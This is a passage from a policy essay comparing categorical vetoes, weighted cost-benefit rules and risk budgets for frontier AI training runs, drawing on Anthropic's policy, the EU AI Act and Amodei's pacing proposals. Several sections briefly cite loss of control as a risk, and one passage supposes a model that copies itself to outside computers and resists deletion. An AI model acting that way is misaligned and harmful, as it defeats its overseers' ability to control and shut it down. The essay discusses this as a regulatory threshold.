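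A weighted rule comes under the same pressure. A country with 4% of the world's population that counts only its own citizens would value their survival at $320 trillion, instead of the $8,000 trillion for the whole world. If it received the whole $2 trillion benefit of the example run, its break-even risk would be 0.625%, twenty-five times the world's figure. It would approve the unguarded run because the expected loss to its own people is only $0.32 trillion.

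That country would not even pay for the safety measure, because it costs $0.3 trillion and would save the country's citizens an expected $0.288 trillion, although it would save the world $7.2 trillion. The calculation is correct from the country's point of view, but it leaves out the 96% of people at risk who are not its citizens.

Competition can distort the calculation even for a developer who weighs the effects on everyone. Suppose two developers each believe that the other will train without the safety measure unless they do so first, and that only the first run will bring any benefit or danger. Each concludes that its own run adds no risk, since extinction is equally likely either way. If using the safety measure would let the rival finish first, it would achieve nothing. Both developers therefore skip it and race, although the world would be $6 trillion better off if neither trained.

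Anthropic anticipated this reasoning in its new policy, which uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for arguments that the danger from its own models is small relative to the danger from other companies' models. When such an argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. The company has also promised to state when the danger is high in absolute terms. These are useful protections against self-deception, but they do not stop the company from going ahead.

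One advantage of a weighted rule under competition is that a company can relax it gradually. A company that cannot sustain a long pause can still keep the safeguards it can sustain, as Anthropic did with its level 3 protections. A company that abandons a veto has no safeguards left unless it has other rules. But people notice when a company drops a veto, and they can protest. A company that applies a weighted rule can become less cautious by changing an assumption about its rivals, and outsiders may never see the change.

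### Binding every developer

The history of Anthropic's policy is strong evidence against relying on a categorical rule that a company writes, interprets and enforces for itself. It provides much less evidence about a veto that governments impose on every developer. Under that veto, a company that stopped would not lose its lead to a domestic rival, because the rival would have to stop too. A national law would still leave foreign competitors free to continue, which is why the MIRI agreement relies on inspections in both the United States and China.

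Some defenders of a veto would say that a rival's recklessness never justifies one's own. Jonas applied this view to nations, denying that a leader may risk humanity to save the country. But the duty he defended was to keep humanity in existence, so anyone who accepts it must care whether restraint lowers the danger. A company that stops alone can reasonably hope to set an example, warn governments or slow the race. If it does none of these, it has avoided taking part in the danger but has not reduced it.

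Many people inside the industry want a collective solution. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. This request fits the trust game, where each side would slow down if it were confident that the other would too. But it is much weaker than a veto, because tools for slowing down do not determine when anyone must use them. Axios called "pacing" the "more anodyne term" that the companies had settled on while neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

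Companies may also be unable to coordinate without the government. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed pausing voluntarily alongside rival laboratories, but Siddiqui noted that agreement might be difficult. TechSpot linked an antitrust lawsuit to Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, called for collective action by the laboratories together with government measures to change their incentives and monitor them. A government could make a joint pause lawful and punish any company that broke it, but it would need other governments' cooperation to stop developers abroad.

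## Ways to combine a veto with weighing

A government that could bind every developer would still need a rule to decide which training runs to stop. It would have at least four ways to combine a veto with weighing.

The simplest way is to veto existential threats and weigh everything else. The regulator first refuses any project that credibly threatens humanity's existence, whatever its benefits. It then weighs the risks and benefits of the remaining projects, including those that might cause a catastrophe from which humanity could recover. For example, it would weigh a model that might help criminals black out a city. The regulator has to accept some very small chance of extinction, or it would veto every frontier model.

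Another design is a risk budget. The regulator chooses the set of projects with the greatest expected net benefit, provided that their combined chance of causing an existential catastrophe stays within a fixed limit.

British industrial safety regulation sorts risks into three bands. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for nuclear plants, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, which engineers call risk acceptance criteria, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. This is stricter than ordinary weighing, because British law requires the operator to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

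For example, suppose a second safety measure would cut the guarded run's risk from 0.01% to 0.001% and cost $1 trillion. The reduction in risk is worth $0.72 trillion, so the weighted rule would not require the measure. A regulator who considered a cost grossly disproportionate only if it was more than twice the benefit would require it, and the run would still have a net benefit of $0.62 trillion.

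The remaining design is a temporary veto, followed by weighing once developers have shown that a project is safe. The Future of Life Institute and MIRI have proposed the veto, but a regulator would also need a rule for what happens after it lifts. Weighing would catch some of the mistakes of a loose safety test, such as passing a run with almost a 1% chance of causing extinction.

The table applies each design to the running example, on the assumption that no safety measure exists for the $10 trillion run. The three bands have limits at 0.05% and 0.0001%, and the temporary veto ends for a run once tests show a risk of 0.01% or less.

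| Rule | Unguarded run worth $2 trillion | Unguarded run worth $10 trillion | One guarded run | Sixth guarded run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing alone | Refuses | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Veto above 0.05% per run, weighing below | Refuses | Refuses | Allows | Allows |
| Risk budget of 0.05% for all runs | Refuses | Refuses | Allows | Refuses |
| Three bands | Refuses | Refuses | Allows if no further safeguard is reasonable | Same as for one run |
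| Temporary veto | Refuses | Refuses | Allows once tests confirm the risk | Same as for one run |

All four combinations forbid the $10 trillion run, which weighing alone would allow. Only the risk budget stops the sixth guarded run, because the other rules apply to each run separately. These other rules therefore have the weakness shown by Jackson and Smith's example of two skiers, although a regulator could apply the three bands to the total risk instead.

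### How a risk budget works

The rule for a risk budget is to

maximise expected net benefit subject to *P*(existential catastrophe) ≤ *ε*.

Here *P* is the chance that at least one of the approved projects causes an existential catastrophe, and *ε* is the highest chance the regulator will accept. The expected net benefit includes the expected loss from extinction, with survival valued at $8,000 trillion. A project therefore needs a positive expected net benefit, and approving it must not raise *P* above *ε*.

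Suppose the risk budget *ε* is 0.05%. Each guarded run carries a 0.01% risk and brings $1.7 trillion after paying for the safety measure, or $0.9 trillion after also subtracting the expected loss. Five runs use up the budget and yield $4.5 trillion net of expected losses. The regulator refuses a sixth because it would raise the total risk to about 0.06%, even though it would bring another $1.7 trillion before subtracting its expected loss.

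A regulator without a budget could refuse the sixth run by valuing survival at $17,000 trillion or more, which would raise the run's expected loss to at least $1.7 trillion. But the first five runs offer the same benefit at the same risk, so the regulator would approve all six at any lower value and none at any higher value. At exactly $17,000 trillion, approving and refusing are equally good, so it would have no reason to stop after five.

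Therefore, no fixed value of survival can reproduce the budget's decisions when the runs are identical. Under the budget, the regulator refuses the sixth run because of the five before it, whereas under the weighted rule those five matter only if they change the sixth run's benefit or risk. The earlier proposal for a ceiling on total benefits did stop a series of identical runs, but only because each run added less benefit once the total approached the ceiling.

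### When the projects differ

A limit behaves much more like a heavier weight on survival when some projects are worth more than others. Suppose eight projects each carry a 0.01% risk and, after paying for safeguards, would bring $5, $4, $3, $2.5, $2, $1.5, $1.2 and $1 trillion. Each would bring more than its expected loss of $0.8 trillion, so a regulator who only weighed benefits against expected losses would approve all eight. If the limit allows only five, the regulator would choose the five most valuable.

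A regulator without a risk budget who valued survival at $17,500 trillion would choose the same five projects, because each project would then have to bring at least $1.75 trillion in benefits. Any value between $15,000 trillion and $20,000 trillion would lead to the same choice. Economists call the extra weight a shadow price, meaning the benefit people give up because a limit stops them from taking a little more risk.

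The resemblance ends if the benefits change. If all eight projects became ten times as valuable, the regulator who valued survival at $17,500 trillion would approve every one, and the total risk would rise to 0.08%. The regulator with the risk budget would still approve only five. Developers could compete for room in the budget by promising greater benefits, but they could not enlarge it. A fixed risk budget therefore preserves most of what supporters of a veto want, while letting society choose the best uses of the risk it accepts.

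A budget also gives developers a stronger reason to improve safety. Suppose that spending another $0.3 trillion on each guarded run would halve its risk to 0.005%. This would prevent $0.4 trillion of expected loss per run, a net gain of only $0.1 trillion. But the budget would then allow ten runs instead of five, and if there were ten runs worth doing, the total net benefit would rise from $4.5 trillion to $10 trillion.

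### Maximising the average above a floor

Some experimental evidence suggests that people like rules of this kind. In experiments described in their 1992 book, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked small groups to agree on a principle for distributing income before anyone knew which share they would receive. The groups could maximise the average income or, as John Rawls recommended, make the lowest income as high as possible. Most groups instead chose to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

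Sunstein uses this result as indirect support for his view of precaution. He thinks a sensible society would similarly guard against especially bad outcomes without always following maximin. The comparison is helpful because the participants rejected both extreme rules. They didn't want to give up large gains to raise the lowest income slightly, or to leave anyone destitute for the sake of the average.

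The comparison with extinction is less exact because the participants could guarantee that nobody would fall below the minimum. If the minimum is humanity's survival, the equivalent guarantee is a zero chance of extinction, which is a strict veto. A risk budget allows a small chance of extinction, and the participants were not asked how small that chance should be.

They also concerned how to divide income between people, some of whom would do better than others. Extinction would kill everyone, so a rule that protects the worst-off person has no special role there. The participants were dividing modest sums in an experiment, which tells us little about how they would treat a danger to the species. Sunstein himself warns that people's intuitions may not show what rationality requires.

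Even so, the experiments support combining weighing with a firm limit as a political compromise. People who do not know whether they will gain or lose from AI might well accept a rule of pursuing large benefits within a limit on disaster. They would still have to agree on the limit, and the experiments do not help with that.

### Bans and graded duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act combines bans with duties that depend on how risky a system is. Article 5 prohibits certain practices outright, including social scoring and some kinds of manipulation. An amending law came into force on 27 July 2026. It added two prohibited practices to the existing eight and removed none, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

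The two new bans have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or material depicting child sexual abuse, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

Developers of high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants, may sell them if they manage the risks. The amendment delayed these duties until December 2027 for high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The existing bans stayed in force. One amendment is weak evidence, but it suggests that governments find a short list of bans easier to keep to than a large set of graded duties.

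The ten bans protect people from abuses such as surveillance, manipulation and sexual exploitation, and none concerns an existential threat. A developer could train a model capable of ending humanity without breaking Article 5. The Act shows that a legislature can put categorical and weighted rules in one law, but not that one would accept a veto on frontier training.

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models come closer. They have applied since August 2025. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including by recalling models (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A developer can comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) helped to draft. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk".

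Commitment 4 of the code requires companies that sign it to specify how much systemic risk is acceptable, determine whether their model meets that standard, and then use the result to decide whether to proceed with developing, selling or using the model. The systemic risks include loss of control, so this requirement could stop a training run that threatened humanity's existence.

Each company writes its own criteria, which weakens the code. In the running example, a company with a 0.05% limit would stop the unguarded run, while one with a 1% limit could proceed and still follow its criteria. The code is also voluntary, as its chairs and vice-chairs emphasise, but a company that does not sign must find another way to comply with the Act.

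The code does ask for a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin should allow for tests that fail to reveal a model's full abilities, improvements made after testing, and safeguards that people get around. If a regulator doubled each estimated risk as a margin, each guarded run would use 0.02% of the budget, and only two would fit instead of five. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave such margins out.

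### Amodei's proposals for blocking models

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that the US government make this decision instead of companies. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. Qualified outsiders would test each model for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model's release if the tests revealed an unacceptable risk.

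Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied the essay, would apply these rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. The compute threshold is ten times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training altogether.

The June power covered only releases, so it would not have stopped a company from training a dangerous model and using it internally. Amodei said the measures were meant for threats to public safety, and he expected that more aggressive rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear weapons material and threatened humanity. Loss of control was already on his list, so the June plan could have blocked some models that posed an existential threat. However, he did not design it as a veto on extinction risks.

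On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. The legislation would let the government block training and internal use as well as releases. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes the condition for blocking a project as "an unacceptable risk to the public".

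Whether this is a veto depends on what "unacceptable" means. Officials are weighing if they may accept a greater risk from a more useful model. If they set the risk limit before looking at benefits, they are vetoing any model that exceeds it. Amodei asks for a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, but a fair process doesn't determine which of these rules officials should follow.

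Two other parts of the November plan resemble a temporary veto. One would block training or release when a model's abilities passed certain thresholds without matching gains in safety and security, according to the technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The other would make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to build its successor. The thresholds would hold a developer back until safety improved, but the waiting period would end on a fixed date even if nobody had learned anything. It would give researchers time to find problems, but a separate rule would have to set out what happens if they find one.

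Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that developers can make the risk of disaster very small by training models carefully, examining them and holding them back when something looks wrong. If he is right, a regulator could block dangerous training runs and still let careful developers continue.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with present systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. This disagreement affects how many runs a risk budget allows. If careful work can reduce a run's risk to 0.01%, a budget of 0.05% allows five runs. If no available method can get the risk below 1%, the same budget allows none and has the same effect as a ban.

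The table shows which of these measures could stop an existential threat.

| Measure | What it can stop | Does it cover existential threats? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Ten prohibited practices | No |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Development, sale or use that fails a company's own criteria | Yes, through loss of control, but with no common limit |
| Amodei's June proposal | Release of a model with unacceptable risks | Partly, though he aimed it at threats to public safety |
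| Amodei's November proposal | Training, internal use or release with unacceptable risks | Yes, through loss of control, but with no stated limit |

Of these measures, only the European rules are in operation, because Amodei's plans are still proposals. Neither the code nor the November plan gives a number for *ε*, which largely determines what a risk budget permits.

### Where to set the limit

Critics can fairly call any such number arbitrary, since a regulator who chose 0.05% could not show that 0.04% would be wrong. A little arbitrariness is tolerable, as it is with speed limits, but the plausible limits for AI differ by far more than that. The nuclear industry's upper limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, while Huw Price suggested 1 in 10 million for threats to the species. Ziosi and colleagues note that US aviation rules allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once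 in a billion flight hours. A regulator could not settle the limit for AI from these figures, because the industrial ones cover different periods and much smaller disasters, and Price took his from aviation.

The regulator can choose a limit less arbitrarily by working out the value per life that it implies. Weighing would rule out a sixth guarded run at $17,000 trillion, or about $2.1 million for each person alive. The 0.05% budget is therefore less cautious than ordinary American cost-benefit analysis, which uses about $10 million per life and would rule out even the first guarded run.

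This is a good reason to keep the weighing test alongside the limit. The limit protects people if the regulator undervalues survival or developers promise enormous benefits, and weighing protects them if the regulator sets the limit too high. Treating 0.05% as a level of risk that developers are entitled to impose would remove the second protection.

A single limit also means that a regulator would approve a project with a 0.05% risk but refuse one with a 0.051% risk, although their expected losses differ by only $0.08 trillion. The three bands reduce this problem at the lower limit, because a developer just above it must consider further safeguards but does not have to stop. At the upper limit, the decision is still all or nothing.

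### Staying just below the line

The abrupt change gives developers a strong reason to slightly understate their projects' risks. Suppose a run would bring $10 trillion and carries a 0.06% risk. If the developer reported 0.05%, the expected loss would appear to be $4 trillion instead of $4.8 trillion. A regulator who only weighed would approve the run either way. With a 0.05% limit, the regulator would refuse the run at its true risk but approve it at the false figure.

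Companies can also avoid a limit by training a model with slightly less computing power than the law covers, or by dividing one project into several. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may exploit the thresholds and definitions in any classification system, and that general-purpose models are especially hard to classify because they have many uses.

If a veto covers only existential threats, regulators and developers may also dispute whether humanity could recover from a catastrophe. A developer might admit that a model could kill a billion people but argue that the survivors would rebuild. If the regulator accepted this guess, the project would move from the veto to the weighing stage. At $1 million per life, a 0.1% chance of a billion deaths is an expected loss of $1 trillion, so the regulator would approve this terrible risk for a training run worth $2 trillion.

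The regulator could prevent this by treating a threat as existential unless the developer showed that recovery was likely. The veto would then also cover some dangers that humanity could survive. That drawback seems acceptable for disasters on the scale of a billion deaths, where confident predictions about recovery would be hard to believe. Applying the same rule to an attack on a city's power supply would be excessive.

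Companies can also stay below a limit by counting each danger separately. Suppose a model has a 0.02% chance of causing extinction through a biological weapon, a 0.02% chance through a cyberattack that starts a nuclear war, and a 0.02% chance through loss of control. Each figure is below a 0.05% limit, but the total is about 0.06%. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers' safety policies usually judge dangers one at a time, and researchers have not settled how to combine them. For extinction at least, it seems fairly clear that the regulator should add the probabilities, allowing for any overlap, because the harm is the same whatever causes it.

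It is much harder to put extinction on the same scale as discrimination, invasions of privacy or loss of trust. If the risk budget covers only existential catastrophe, no one has to do this before deciding whether a project is too dangerous. The other harms belong in the weighing stage.

### Limits on risks that nobody can measure

A risk budget requires an estimate of the chance of extinction from each run. Ziosi and colleagues point out that AI developers usually rely on capability thresholds instead. A capability test shows what a model might be able to do, but not how many people would try to misuse it, how well the safeguards would work or how much damage would follow.

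A regulator could base its veto on capabilities rather than probabilities, for example by refusing any model that can copy itself to outside computers and resist deletion. That rule would be easier to apply, but it would no longer limit the total risk. Two models with the same ability might have very different safeguards, and the rule would not specify how many such models were too many.

The four designs need different amounts of information. The risk budget needs the most, because an error in any estimate changes how much of the budget is left. The three bands need only a rough estimate. A run with an estimated risk of 0.01% stays in the middle band of the table above even if the true figure is nearly five times higher or a hundred times lower. A temporary veto ends only when there is evidence of safety, so the project stays on hold without it.

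But the three bands give little help when the range is as wide as the earlier one for the guarded run, from 0.0001% to 1%. The bottom of that range is broadly acceptable and the top is twenty times the upper limit, so the decision again depends on which figure the regulator uses. A regulator could also use robust decision-making, a method from climate planning that Ziosi and colleagues describe. Planners test each option against many possible futures and look for one that performs acceptably in most of them. Ziosi and colleagues note that the method is largely untested for frontier AI, and a policy that does well in most futures might still end in extinction in the rest.

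Ziosi and colleagues also consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to dangerous activities whose risks are very uncertain. This is a problem for both the limit and the weighing part of every combination. Under deep uncertainty, a temporary veto looks more defensible than a precise budget because it doesn't require distinguishing a 0.05% risk from a 0.06% risk. Once developers had produced better evidence, the regulator could introduce a budget or three bands.

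### Who gets to use the budget?

If the world accepts a total risk of 0.05% and that limit allows only five guarded runs, someone has to decide which developers may carry them out. Giving each developer its own 0.05% budget would defeat the purpose of the limit, since ten developers could together create a risk of about 0.5%. The same would happen if every country set its own budget without counting the others' budgets.

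If a regulator approved projects in the order they arrived, developers would have a reason to rush their applications, which is a poor incentive in a system meant to encourage caution. More valuable projects could also be shut out. Suppose the developers of the three least valuable of the eight projects applied first. Those projects would use 0.03% of the budget, leaving room for only the two best of the remaining five. The approved projects would bring $12.7 trillion before subtracting expected losses, $3.8 trillion less than the best five.

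An auction would favour highly profitable projects, which may not be the ones with the greatest public benefit. A model that replaced office workers might earn far more than one that found treatments for diseases of the poor. A public body could compare the benefits directly, but it would have to judge business plans and medical forecasts as well as safety, and it would face intense lobbying.

Developers might also ask for credit when they reduce other dangers. Safety engineers sometimes accept a new risk if someone has reduced another by at least as much, a principle that Ziosi and colleagues call "globally at least equivalent". The vaccines and disease monitoring in the earlier example cut the risk of extinction from other causes by 0.15 percentage points, so a developer who paid for them could ask to do fifteen more guarded runs. Total risk would not rise if the estimates for both the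 runs and the health measures were right, but a developer could use an optimistic estimate of the vaccines' effect to justify a real danger from AI.

The developers competing for room in the budget should not set *ε*, estimate their own risks or choose which projects go first. Karpf (2026) replied to Amodei's September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioning whether the industry should regulate itself and pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A leading company might gain from a limit that left little room for those behind it. This doesn't show that Amodei's plan is wrong, and he too says that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents, and the companies have to meet it.

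A public regulator would have more legitimacy than a company, but a regulator in one country would still accept risks for people in other countries. Some researchers cited by Ziosi and colleagues want panels of affected people to help set the limits. These panels could discuss how much risk the public would accept and which benefits might justify it. They could not obtain the consent of eight billion people, so the objection about consent in Jonas's wager argument would still apply, though less strongly than when a company decides alone.

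The regulator also has to decide how long the budget must last. If society accepted a new 0.05% every year, the chance of an existential catastrophe would reach almost 5% after a century. If 0.05% had to last forever, the first five guarded runs would use it all, and later generations could take no further risk, even for much better reasons. The regulator could divide the budget between periods, but would have to fix the schedule before the first run and keep to it, because refilling the budget after each safe run would remove the limit on the whole series.
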